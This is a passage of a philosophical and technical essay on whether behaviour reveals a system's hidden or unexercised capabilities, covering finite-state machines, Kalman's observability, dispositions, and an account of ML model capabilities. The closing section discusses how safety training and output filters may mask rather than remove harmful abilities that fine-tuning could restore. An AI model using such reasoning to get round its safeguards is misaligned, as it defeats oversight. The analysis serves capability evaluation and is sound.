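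The training data partly limit the average outcomes. Only types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, show what happens when Z is 1. They all do well with treatment 1, so the average outcome for treatment 1 with Z set to 1 lies between 0.4 and 1, depending on the other 60%. Only half of them do well with treatment 0, so its average lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these lower bounds were above zero, so both remain possible.

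Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues extends this comparison to other cases. If the outcome Y is 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the individual, the observer can rule out decision d* when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1,

where z is the value that the change imposes and the probabilities come from the training environment. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for every pair there are models that fit all the data and rank the two decisions in opposite orders. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the observer already has all of it.

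The bounds narrow when the new situation was common in training. In the medical example, the interval of possible differences between the treatments has width 2(1 − P(Z = 1)), which is 1.2. If Z were 1 for 95% of patients, the width would be 0.1, and a modest difference between the treatments would be enough to rule one out. The bounds can also narrow if the agent is grounded in several environments, or if the observer knows something about the causal structure, such as which variables share no hidden causes.

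If the observer and the agent know only that something about Z has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, and both lower bounds fall to −1. Some data from the new environment may help. For example, if Z is 1 for 90% of the new patients, the bounds are −0.55 and −1. Bellot and colleagues also relaxed the grounding assumption by letting the agent's beliefs about the training environment be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 in a standard measure of distance between distributions. The original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 then fell to −0.55 and −0.88.

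They found that behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent considers its decisions fair. They define a decision as fair if the agent believes that the person's expected outcome would have been the same in a different group. Whatever the data, the possible values of the difference between these two expected outcomes span an interval of width 1 that includes zero. The observer can therefore never conclude that the agent believes a decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

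The prediction results support only part of the view that a history never settles what a system can do. Even unlimited data from one environment may not determine what an agent will choose in another, though sometimes it does. An agent that performs well across many environments can reveal much more, because its policies may be enough to infer much of its world model.

### Observers with physical limits

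Moore's experimenter reads every output perfectly and uses no resources to do so. A real observer is a physical system and must interact with an object to learn about it. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) studied how this requirement limits what an observer can learn in a toy model of classical particles with positions and momenta. The model's laws are deterministic, and the observer knows them.

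The observer's record is part or all of the observer's own physical state. A partial record might contain the positions of the observer's particles but not their momenta. To measure an object, the observer lets it interact with a second system, such as an instrument, whose initial state the observer may know completely, partly or not at all. Gonda and colleagues asked what the record could then reveal about the object. In the table, "half" means at most half of the object's variables, such as its positions but not its momenta.

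| What the observer knows about the instrument's initial state | Object's state before the interaction | Object's state after the interaction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half with a partial record, all with a complete one | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half with a partial record, all with a complete one | Half with a partial record, all with a complete one | Half |
| Everything | All | All | All |

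An observer who knows nothing about the instrument can still learn about the object's past by making the two exchange states. The record then shows the object's old state, but the object now has the instrument's old state, which the observer doesn't know. No other interaction would reveal the object's new state to this observer either. The object and the instrument could have started in any combination of states, so under the model's laws they could also end in any combination, and the record therefore carries no information about the object's new state.

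A measurement is repeatable if doing it again immediately would give the same answer. Gonda and colleagues consider a limit on repeatable measurements their most important result. If the observer records its own state completely and knows half of the instrument's initial state, one interaction can reveal everything about the object's past, and a different one can reveal everything about its new state. But a repeatable measurement has to give information about both at once, and it reveals at most half.

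All of these limits disappear if the observer knows the instrument's initial state completely and keeps at least a partial record. They limit what an observer can learn about a system's state, whereas Moore's second theorem concerns a machine whose rules the experimenter doesn't know. A physical observer of an unknown machine could face both problems, since it would have to work out the machine's rules from measurements that may miss or disturb part of the machine's state.

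### The appeal to simplicity

Few people would take the nine-state machine seriously. The record gives no reason to expect the output to change on the eighth input rather than the ninth, and a one-state machine that always outputs 0 would produce the same record. Defenders of induction therefore reply to Moore that we should prefer simpler hypotheses (Occam's razor). In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff formalized this principle with a prior that roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it.

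Such a prior leads to good predictions. Suppose that every hypothesis is deterministic, that the outputs are 0 or 1, and that the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻ᴷ. The observer always predicts the output with more total weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true hypothesis survives. The observer therefore makes at most K errors, however long the record is.

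A prior can also deal with delayed changes like that of the nine-state machine. Suppose an observer gives probability 1/2 to a machine that always outputs 0 and, for each n ≥ 1, probability 1/(2n(n + 1)) to a machine that first outputs 1 after n inputs. These probabilities add up to 1. After N inputs that have produced only zeros, the probability that the machine always outputs 0 is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 0.99 after 98 inputs. A surprise remains possible, as Moore proved, but it becomes less likely with each zero.

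This doesn't work for the five-state machine, because its output changes after a particular pattern of inputs, not a particular time. Suppose its shortest program is 25 bits longer than that of the machine that always outputs 0. The prior odds against it are then 2²⁵ to one, or about 34 million to one, and they stay there until the inputs contain aba. Until then, if the machine is the five-state one, the observer predicts every output correctly but remains almost certain of the wrong machine. The limit of K errors still holds, but it covers only the inputs that arrive.

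Agents that choose their own inputs have the same problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives conditions under which a Bayesian agent learns to judge correctly how good its chosen actions are, though it may never find out how good the alternatives would have been. *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that the agent's model of its environment need not converge to the truth. An agent that never sends aba can become very good at predicting the results of the inputs it does send without learning what aba would do.

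The prior also depends on the programming language. A language could have a very short command for the five-state machine and none for the machine that always outputs 0. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that mixing any hypothesis from a very broad class into a prior of Solomonoff's kind produces another prior of the same kind. We can therefore give that hypothesis any weight below 1. Evidence usually makes such choices less important over time, but a record without aba contains no evidence for or against the five-state machine, so the choice of language determines which of the two machines we favor.

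Philosophers also disagree about whether Solomonoff's method justifies a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that it doesn't, and that the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a computer could generate the data. Sterkenburg (2026) presents the method in *Solomonoff Induction* as an attempt to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and shows that the attempt fails. His proof generalises an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting zeros and ones, we can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability.

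Sterkenburg is more favourable to simplicity in a different setting. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2023) defends a qualified justification for it, based on a standard machine learning method that picks, from a chosen class of hypotheses, the one with the fewest errors on a sample. If the class is simple enough, the error rate on the sample is a good guide to the error rate on new cases. But the usual guarantee requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the sample. If that distribution never produces aba, a hypothesis can be wrong about aba without its error rate rising.

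Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation may still be unable to infer the person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation. That knowledge leaves no unrealised capabilities to discover.

They split the person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, so that p(R) = π. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. If a woman always orders tea, for example, she may like tea and choose well, or she may dislike it and reliably choose what she likes least.

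For any policy π, there are three pairs of planner and reward that fit it but that no one would consider reasonable. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The second combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. The third reverses the signs of both, so the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward for doing whatever π does is −1. We can build all three from π with a few short operations, and we can compute π from any pair that fits it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that in any reasonable programming language, these pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. By a similar argument, reversing both signs in the true pair gives a pair of similar complexity with exactly the opposite preferences.

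A small difference in complexity can still matter a lot. If one pair is ten bits longer than another, Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter one by about a thousand to one, so these results don't rule out that the true pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest. They argue that such a pair would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They also point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that no one has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour.

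These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might combine something like their real preferences with their real way of planning. In that case, the three unreasonable pairs would be slightly longer, since we would have to build them from that program's output. Even then, the case for the true pair would depend on a fixed number of bits in a particular language. Further observation couldn't strengthen it, because the observer already knows all of the person's behaviour.

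An observer who has only a history faces a harder version of this problem. To predict what the woman would do in a café without tea, the observer might first try to work out what she likes, but the possible answers lead to different predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions.

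## The view that a state without observable effect is no part of the system

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do but still can't work out what the person wants. Similarly, an observer who knew every output the five-state machine could give from state 0 would still not know whether it has a state 4, or whether a sixth state copies state 0. One response is that this observer has missed nothing, because a state is only a predictive summary of the past. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) informally defines the state as the least information about a system's past that is enough to predict that past's effect on its future. By this standard, two states that always lead to the same outputs are one state, and a state that can never occur is not part of the system.

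State 3 meets the standard even if it never occurs, because the inputs aba would reveal it. The view therefore includes unrealised capabilities and excludes only differences that no input sequence could reveal. It also assumes complete knowledge of how the system would respond, which no finite record provides.

### Merging histories with the same future

The standard way to build a machine from its behaviour comes from John Myhill and from Anil Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). Suppose we know the output after every input sequence from a fixed start. We put two sequences u and v in the same group if they have the same future, meaning that the output after uw is the same as the output after vw for every input sequence w. Each group becomes a state. Its output is the output after any of its members, and input a leads from the group of u to the group of ua. It doesn't matter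 which member we pick, because if u and v have the same future, then so do ua and va. This is because following ua with w is the same as following u with aw.

From state 0, the five-state machine outputs 1 exactly when its inputs so far contain aba. This gives four groups:

| Inputs so far | Shortest example | Output now | Output after a | Output after ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aba, and the latest inputs could not begin one | No inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
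| No aba, ending in a | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No aba, ending in ab | ab | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contain aba | aba | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The groups match states 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the same arrows between them. State 4 disappears because no input sequence leads to it from state 0.

No machine with fewer states has this behaviour. Any machine that has it must be in a different state after each of the input sequences a, ab, aba and the empty sequence, because for any two of these, some test in the table gives different outputs. A machine with exactly four states and this behaviour must be this one with the states renamed. Some behaviours need infinitely many states. For example, a device that outputs 1 whenever it has received equally many a's and b's needs a separate state for each possible difference between the two counts, so no finite machine can replace it.

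If we have a machine's table, we can find its smallest version by deleting the unreachable states and merging the indistinguishable ones. In the six-state version, a copy of state 0 follows state 2 on input b. We delete state 4, which is unreachable, and group the rest by output, which puts state 3 on its own. Input a leads from state 2 to state 3 but keeps the others in their group, so we split off state 2. Input b leads from state 1 to state 2, which is now in a separate group, while state 0 and its copy stay where they are, so we split off state 1. Nothing separates state 0 from its copy, so we merge them, leaving four states.

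Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, apply a similar idea to an agent coupled to its environment. To avoid attributing symbolic representations to the agent, they ask whether its past pattern of sensing and acting reliably determines the future pattern. If it doesn't, one can divide the agent's sensory categories more finely until it does, and they prove that there is a unique minimal way to do this. But if the categories only have to be good enough for the agent to reach some goal, there can be several minimal ways to divide them, which they compare to different adaptations to the same demands.

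### Kalman's four parts

Kalman proved a similar result for linear systems, where each variable is a number and its next value is a weighted sum of the current values and the input. He worked mainly in continuous time, but the theory carries over to systems that change in steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + Guₜ, yₜ = Hxₜ.

Here x is the list of hidden variables, u is the input, y is the output, and F, G and H contain the weights. In the example below, a prime marks the value at the next step:

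x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + u
x₂′ = 2x₂
x₃′ = 0.9x₃ + u
y = x₁ + x₂

Suppose all three variables start at zero, which engineers call starting from rest, and the system receives a single input of 1 followed by zeros:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

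When the system starts from rest, x₂ never changes, and x₃ changes but never affects the output. The system z′ = 0.5z + u with output y = z, also started from rest, then gives the same outputs as the original for every input sequence, so an observer needs only one variable to predict them.

Kalman showed that we can choose the variables of any linear system so that they fall into four parts, according to whether each variable is "controllable" (inputs can move it) and whether it is "observable" (it affects the output).

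| Part | Can inputs move it? | Does it affect the output? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | x₃ |
| B | Yes | Yes | x₁ |
| C | No | No | None |
| D | No | Yes | x₂ |

To see why only Part B matters from rest, we can write the output as a sum over past inputs:

yₜ = HG·uₜ₋₁ + HFG·uₜ₋₂ + HF²G·uₜ₋₃ + …

An input that arrived k + 1 steps ago therefore has weight HFᵏG. In the example, each variable's contribution to this weight is the product of the input's effect on the variable, the variable's own growth factor over k steps, and its effect on the output. The contributions are 1·0.5ᵏ·1 for x₁, 0·2ᵏ·1 for x₂ and 1·0.9ᵏ·0 for x₃, which add up to 0.5ᵏ.

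The variables of a real system are rarely separated this neatly. Lall's *Kalman canonical form* gives a way to count the variables in Part B without separating them first. Let R be the set of states that inputs can reach from rest, and N the set of states that produce only zeros when no input arrives. The count is the dimension of R minus the dimension of the overlap between R and N. In the example, R is the plane of all combinations of x₁ and x₃, and N is the line along which only x₃ varies. That line lies inside the plane, so the count is 2 − 1 = 1.

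Kalman's main theorem is that the response from rest determines Part B and nothing else. Any two systems that consist of Part B alone and respond identically differ only in the choice of variables. He compared this with another theorem in Moore's 1956 paper. Moore proved that for any communicating machine, there is exactly one smallest machine, apart from the names of its states, that no single experiment can distinguish from it. Kalman considered the two theorems the same abstract fact in different mathematical settings.

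One of his examples is an electrical circuit with an inductor and a capacitor, which he matched so that their effects at the terminals cancel. In suitable units, the applied voltage changes the average of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but this average doesn't affect the current. The difference between flux and charge does affect the current, but the voltage can't change that difference. If the circuit starts at rest, the current therefore always equals the voltage, as it would in a single resistor, and can be predicted without considering the inductor or the capacitor.

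Kalman also gave a reason to distrust any extra variables in a model built from input-output data. He modelled a system with four inputs and three outputs by two methods. One gave nine variables, the minimum, and the other gave eleven. The data do not determine the properties of the two extra variables, which depend on the modeller's choice of method.

### Random systems

When a system is random, a history determines only the probability of each possible future. We can therefore group histories that give the same probabilities. In computational mechanics, a field that James Crutchfield and others developed to study structure in random processes, these groups are called causal states.

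If an agent in the tiger problem only ever listens, and starts with no idea where the tiger is, its belief depends only on d, how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. Two records share a causal state exactly when they have the same d, because the probability of next hearing the tiger on the left is different for each d. It is 0.5 when d is 0, 0.745 when d is 1 and 0.829 when d is 2. There are therefore infinitely many causal states, although the tiger has only two possible positions. If the past were infinitely long, as computational mechanics usually assumes, the agent would know where the tiger is and only two causal states would remain.

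Merging histories can thus produce a much larger machine than the mechanism that generated the histories. In the five-state machine, the inputs determine the state. But the tiger's position is a random choice that the agent never sees directly, so a machine built from histories has to track all the evidence about it.

Predictive state representations, which Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, define a system's state by predictions about future observations instead of by hidden states. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few tests, from which the predictions for all other tests can be calculated.

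For the listening agent, one prediction is enough. Let q be the probability of hearing the tiger on the left next. Wherever the tiger is, the probability of hearing it first on the left and then on the right is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The probability of hearing it on the left twice is therefore q − 0.1275. Dividing by the probability of what the agent just heard gives the new value of q:

- (q − 0.1275)/q after hearing the tiger on the left
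- 0.1275/(1 − q) after hearing it on the right

With a starting value of 0.5, the first formula gives 0.745, as before. The agent can continue this way indefinitely without a variable for the tiger's position.

Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, takes the idea to its limit with a machine whose states are all possible behaviours. A unifilar machine gives random outputs, but its current state, the input and the output together determine its next state. The listening agent's d is the state of one such machine. A controlled stochastic process is a rule that gives the probability of every output sequence for every input sequence, with the condition that each output may depend only on inputs that came before it. Virgo treats each of these processes as a state. If the machine is in state p, then p gives the probability of each first output o. After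 output o and input i, the machine moves to a new process:

p_new(later outputs | later inputs) = p(o, later outputs | i, later inputs) / p(o).

Virgo proved that every unifilar machine has exactly one map into this one that preserves outputs and transitions, which makes this machine a "terminal object" in category theory. The map sends each state to the process that the original machine would generate from that state, so two states map to the same process exactly when no test can distinguish them. The proof covers distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. In a more general setting, Virgo gives an example with real numbers as inputs where no terminal object exists, because no suitable space contains all the behaviours.

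For a deterministic machine, the map sends each state x to the function fₓ. The first section called the collection of these functions the machine's potential. The map merges states that have the same function, but it doesn't delete any. Each state of the five-state machine has a different function, so state 4 remains. It was missing earlier only because we chose to start from state 0.

All of these constructions let the observer perform any test. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (March 2026), Nixon considers agents that have a limited number of memory states and act in a POMDP for a limited number of steps. Nixon merges two observation histories of equal length if, after either one, every agent in the chosen class would face the same probabilities for its remaining observations. Nixon proved that the result is the unique smallest history-based model that preserves what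 all these agents would observe. In the five-state machine, an observer with time for only one more input could merge states 0 and 1, because telling them apart takes two inputs, ba.

Which histories merge can depend on small details of the limit. In one of Nixon's examples, an agent has a single memory state and no clock, so if it acts deterministically, it must repeat one action forever. It can't distinguish two particular histories by repeating either of its two actions. But an agent that chooses each action by flipping a coin can distinguish them, because one history leads to observation X a quarter of the time, and the other leads to observation Y a quarter of the time.

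Nixon's merged model preserves any score that depends only on what the agent observes and does. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards that depend on hidden states, so a difference the agent can't observe may still affect its reward. Nixon also gives an approximate bound for some of these rewards, but it is too loose to be useful for the standard tiger problem, because the penalty of 100 depends on where the tiger is.

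### Internal stability

Control theory shows how to leave out x₂ and x₃, but it also gives a practical reason to keep them. The one-variable model z′ = 0.5z + u can make an unstable system look safe, since inputs no larger than 1 never push the model's output beyond 2. If electrical noise changes x₂ in the full system from 0 to 0.001, the variable doubles at every step, reaching about 1 after ten steps and about 1,049 after twenty. The output grows with it, and because u has no effect on x₂, the operator can only mask the growth for a while by driving x₁ the other way.

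A hidden variable that doesn't affect the output can be dangerous too, because it gives no warning. If the 0.9 in the equation for x₃ were 1.1, a single input of 1 would leave x₃ above 12,000 a hundred steps later, long after the output had fallen almost to zero. Kalman described how this can happen in an analog computer, which represents variables by physical quantities such as voltages. Noise disturbs an unstable variable that the output doesn't show, and the computer appears to work normally until that variable exceeds the range its components can handle and the computer stops working.

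Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is input-output stable if bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs when it starts from rest. It is internally stable if all its variables return to zero from any starting values once the inputs stop. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, note that the two agree for a minimal system. Checking only the minimal model can therefore miss an instability in the full one, because the modeller may have removed the unstable variables.

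Designers can create such variables by adding a controller whose formula cancels the term for an unstable part of a machine. The term then disappears from the relation between input and output. Kalman objected that this only disconnects the unwanted dynamics without controlling them. The lecture notes *Linear Control System Theory* warn that the cancelled term returns if the system starts away from rest or a disturbance enters elsewhere. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, attributed "numerous inaccurate stability analyses" in the engineering literature to the failure to account for all of a system's dynamics.

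To remedy this, Dahleh and colleagues recommend adding inputs and measuring more outputs. For two subsystems in a feedback loop, the engineer adds an input to each and measures the output of each, which gives four input-output relations. The engineer must check all four because an unstable term can appear in only one of them, and it could be any of the four.

Even this may not be enough if the rules change over time. Kalman pointed out that two such systems can respond identically to every input although one is stable and the other is not. To build an example, we can start with z′ = 0.5z + u and y = z, and define a new variable w = 4ᵗz, where t is the number of steps so far. Then

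w′ = 2w + 4ᵗ⁺¹u and y = w/4ᵗ.

Each system needs its one variable, so nothing can be removed from either. Without input, z halves at every step while w doubles, yet the two systems' outputs are the same. If w were the temperature of a component, the component could overheat while the output shrank toward zero.

### What a minimal description depends on

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that noise is an input, and that the modeller was wrong to leave it out. If we add a separate input to x₂ and a second output that shows x₃, all three variables can move and have visible effects, so the minimal description has three variables. The reply is sound, but it makes the minimal description depend on the interface. If an observer can send only b's to the five-state machine, starting from state 0, a single state that always outputs 0 is enough to describe what they see. The description also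 depends on when we observe the system. Kalman noted that reading a system only at regular intervals can make a variable unobservable if the interval matches the period of one of the system's own oscillations, much as a pendulum seems to hang still if we photograph it once per full swing.

The starting state matters just as much. The minimal version of the five-state machine has four states if the machine starts in state 0, 1 or 2, one if it starts in state 3, and five if it starts in state 4. In the linear example, x₂ drops out only because it starts at exactly zero.

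Lastly, a minimal description assumes that the rules stay fixed. Suppose a faulty repair redirects the b-arrow of state 2 to state 4. The inputs abba would then make the machine's output rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, which was impossible from state 0 before. An engineer with only the four-state version could not have predicted this, because that version has no state 4. Nor could an engineer whose description omits x₂ predict the effect of a loose wire that lets a hundredth of the input u leak into x₂. An input of 0.1 would then cause the disturbance of 0.001 that reaches 1,049 twenty steps later. To know whether such a change is possible, the engineer has to look at how the machine is built, since its responses from rest before the fault would have been the same with or without x₂.

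## The view that a capability can be real without being exercised

An engineer who opens the machine and finds x₂ learns what would happen after a fault that may never occur. Philosophers call such facts dispositions. A glass is disposed to break when struck, and it has this disposition now, even if nothing ever strikes it. Suppose a waiter drops one of two glasses from the same production line. The other has the same shape and material, so it would be strange to call it less fragile merely because nobody dropped it. On this view, an unexercised capability is a present fact about a system, even if the system's history shows no sign of it.

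It is harder to say what makes an unexercised capability real. Rudolf Carnap tried to define dispositions through observable events alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts, his rule for solubility was that if someone puts an object into water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. This doesn't settle whether a lump of sugar that never gets wet is soluble. Many philosophers found that unacceptable, so they turned to defining dispositions by what an object would do under the relevant conditions.

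### Finks and masks

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, uses the name "simple conditional analysis" for the view that an object is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at t. By this standard, the five-state machine in state 2 is disposed to output 1 on input a, because it would output 1 if it received a.

Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had decisively refuted the analysis. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that is attached to a live wire and makes it dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it would not conduct if something did. A disposition that vanishes when tested is called "finkish". The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact, so that the wire would conduct if touched although it is not live now.

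A defender of the simple analysis might object that if the disposition survives the start of the test even briefly, the response should occur, and if it vanishes instantly, the example requires a very odd sort of causation. Lewis answered that many responses take time. Cracks have to spread before a glass breaks, and a fast circuit breaker can cut a current before it has flowed long enough to electrocute anyone.

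A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. The standard example, from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in packing material. When something strikes the parcel, the glass keeps its brittle structure but doesn't break.

We can build both a fink and a mask around the five-state machine. Suppose the machine starts in state 0 and the fink is a guard that watches its inputs. If an a is about to arrive while the machine is in state 2, the guard first moves the machine to state 0. The a then leads to state 1, so the machine never reaches state 3 and every output is 0. For a mask, we can replace the guard with a filter on the output line that turns every 1 into a 0. An observer of either arrangement would see only zeros whatever inputs they sent, so the minimal description of each is a single state, even though the machine's table still contains the arrow from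 state 2 to state 3.

On Lewis's revised definition, an object is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it now has an intrinsic property B that would, together with s, cause r if s occurred and the object kept B for long enough. B must include everything the object itself contributes to the response. Otherwise, a glass with only some of the intrinsic properties it needs to break would count as fragile if a blow would give it the rest.

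B, the property underlying a disposition, has to be intrinsic to the object because other things can also determine what happens to it. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them is the brother's. Likewise, if a sorcerer resolves to cast a protective spell on a glass the moment anything strikes it, the glass is still as fragile as its duplicates from the same factory, since the protection comes from the sorcerer.

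When we ask what a machine would do given an input, we have to keep its transition table fixed throughout, but its state only until the input acts on it. Keeping everything fixed would be simpler, but a machine that must stay in state 2 can't move to state 3. Lewis makes the same point about holding an object's whole intrinsic character fixed, because a glass that can't bend or vibrate can't break.

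Lewis's repair handles finks, but the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. Lewis replied by describing the stimulus more exactly. On this approach, a poison is a substance that kills if someone takes it without its antidote. He suspected that choosing between this description and talk of masks made no substantive difference. Sungho Choi has objected that a packed glass would then lack the disposition to break when struck while its unpacked duplicate has it, contrary to Lewis's claim that duplicates share their dispositions. Choi and Lars Gundersen accept this consequence and use it to defend the simple analysis. Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that a reformulated version of Lewis's analysis can deal with masks.

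Both sides agree that the glass would break if someone unpacked it and then struck it. For our machine, the disagreement is about whether the filter is part of the system. The machine can output 1, but the box containing both the machine and the filter can't.

### Inputs, states and rules

Suppose the five-state machine is in state 0 and has only ever output 0. Someone who says that it could do something else might mean any of the following:

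| Behaviour | What would produce it | What is already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | The inputs aba | The table and a suitable state |
| A drop from 1 to 0 | Input a in state 4 | The table only |
| A rise from 0 to 1 on input b | Redirecting the b-arrow of state 0 to state 3 | Neither the arrow nor any other that would do it |

Outputting 1 is plainly a capability, and the easiest one to compare with human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, and one miles from any court without either. The first has the specific ability to serve, meaning that nothing prevents her from serving, while the second has only the general ability. Our machine can output 1 from either state 2 or state 0, but it needs one input from state 2 and three from state 0.

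The drop cannot be reached from state 0, so it is more like the serve of a player stranded for life on an island without tennis equipment. Lewis's analysis explains why we might still call it a capability. The arrow from state 4 to state 0 exists now, and a technician who can write directly to the machine's memory could use it, though a user who has only the inputs a and b could not. The claim that the machine "can" produce the drop is therefore incomplete without the starting state and who could put the machine in it.

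In the present table, an input of b never raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing one arrow can produce 40 other tables, since each of the ten arrows has four other destinations, and there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to draw all ten. Redirecting three arrows is enough to make the machine copy its inputs. We send the a-arrows of states 0 and 3 to state 0, and the b-arrow of state 0 to state 3. The output is then 0 after every a and 1 after every b, so the right inputs could make the machine print any sequence of zeros and ones, including an encoded novel.

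If rewiring a machine to write novels showed that the original machine had that capability, almost any system we could rewire would have it, along with almost every other capability. The modal analysis discussed in the Stanford entry on abilities has the same weakness. It holds that an agent can do something if the agent does it in some possible world that meets a condition C. The entry calls this a template because the abilities it attributes to an agent depend on the choice of C. If C allows anything that is possible in the widest sense, the analysis counts many acts that no one would say a given person is able to perform.

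A claim about what a machine could do under changed rules can still be useful if it specifies the change. An engineer worried about faults might check all 40 single-arrow changes and find that some allow a dangerous output. This shows how close the machine is to being able to produce that output, but it doesn't mean the present machine has the capability.

The line between a state and a rule also depends on how we describe the system. A programmable computer stores its program in memory. If we count the program as part of the state, installing a new one is an input like any other, and the computer can reach every program its users can install. If we count the program as the rule, installing a new one produces a different machine.

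### When a machine-learning model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a large language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Together these define a function from a list of tokens (words or parts of words) to a score for each possible next token. They treat the prompt and the method of choosing a token from the scores as background conditions, which an evaluator may vary. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the parameters and so produces a different model.

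On a view attributed to most practitioners, a model can do a task if it does so reliably in some set of background conditions. The word "reliably" excludes a program that picks every token at random, which has some chance of producing any text. But reliability is not enough. A man who seems to recognise forged vases may have memorised which vases are forgeries. A model told to answer 57 to every question will answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34, without adding the numbers.

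Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They say a model is able to do a task if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying", without implying that the model has intentions. One way to check for trying is to change the input. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?"

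The same check works on the five-state machine. Suppose the task is to detect aba. From state 0, the machine outputs 1 after baba. If we change the third input to a, it outputs 0, and if we instead add another b in front, it still outputs 1. A machine that starts in state 3 also outputs 1 after baba, but it does the same after baaa, so its correct answer is a coincidence. The rewired machine similarly fails to qualify as a novelist, because its output follows whatever text the sender supplies, and copying explains this better than writing does.

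On this account, a behaviour is a capability if some prompt can reliably elicit it from the existing parameters and it passes the test for coincidence. Harding and Sharadin don't include writing directly to a model's internal activations among the conditions they discuss, so a behaviour that only such an intervention could produce would not qualify. Behaviour that needs new parameters belongs to another model. They also allow for masks, such as a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. A model behind that filter would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but lack the ability in that deployment.

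Safety training is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, usually leaves harmful abilities intact but makes the model try to use them less often. Even if the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to write hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Keith Lehrer raised the same problem for human abilities with the example of a man who has a pathological aversion to red candy. The man would take a piece if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to.

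Harding and Sharadin suggest amending their account to require that some action that would accomplish the task be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it. Under this amendment, the perfectly trained model lacks the ability. Without it, the account's use of "tried" can permit a change of rule, since the only way to make this model try may be to alter its parameters. They accept that if very little fine-tuning restores a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model could already do it, and they suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the computing power needed.

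### What one answer leaves out

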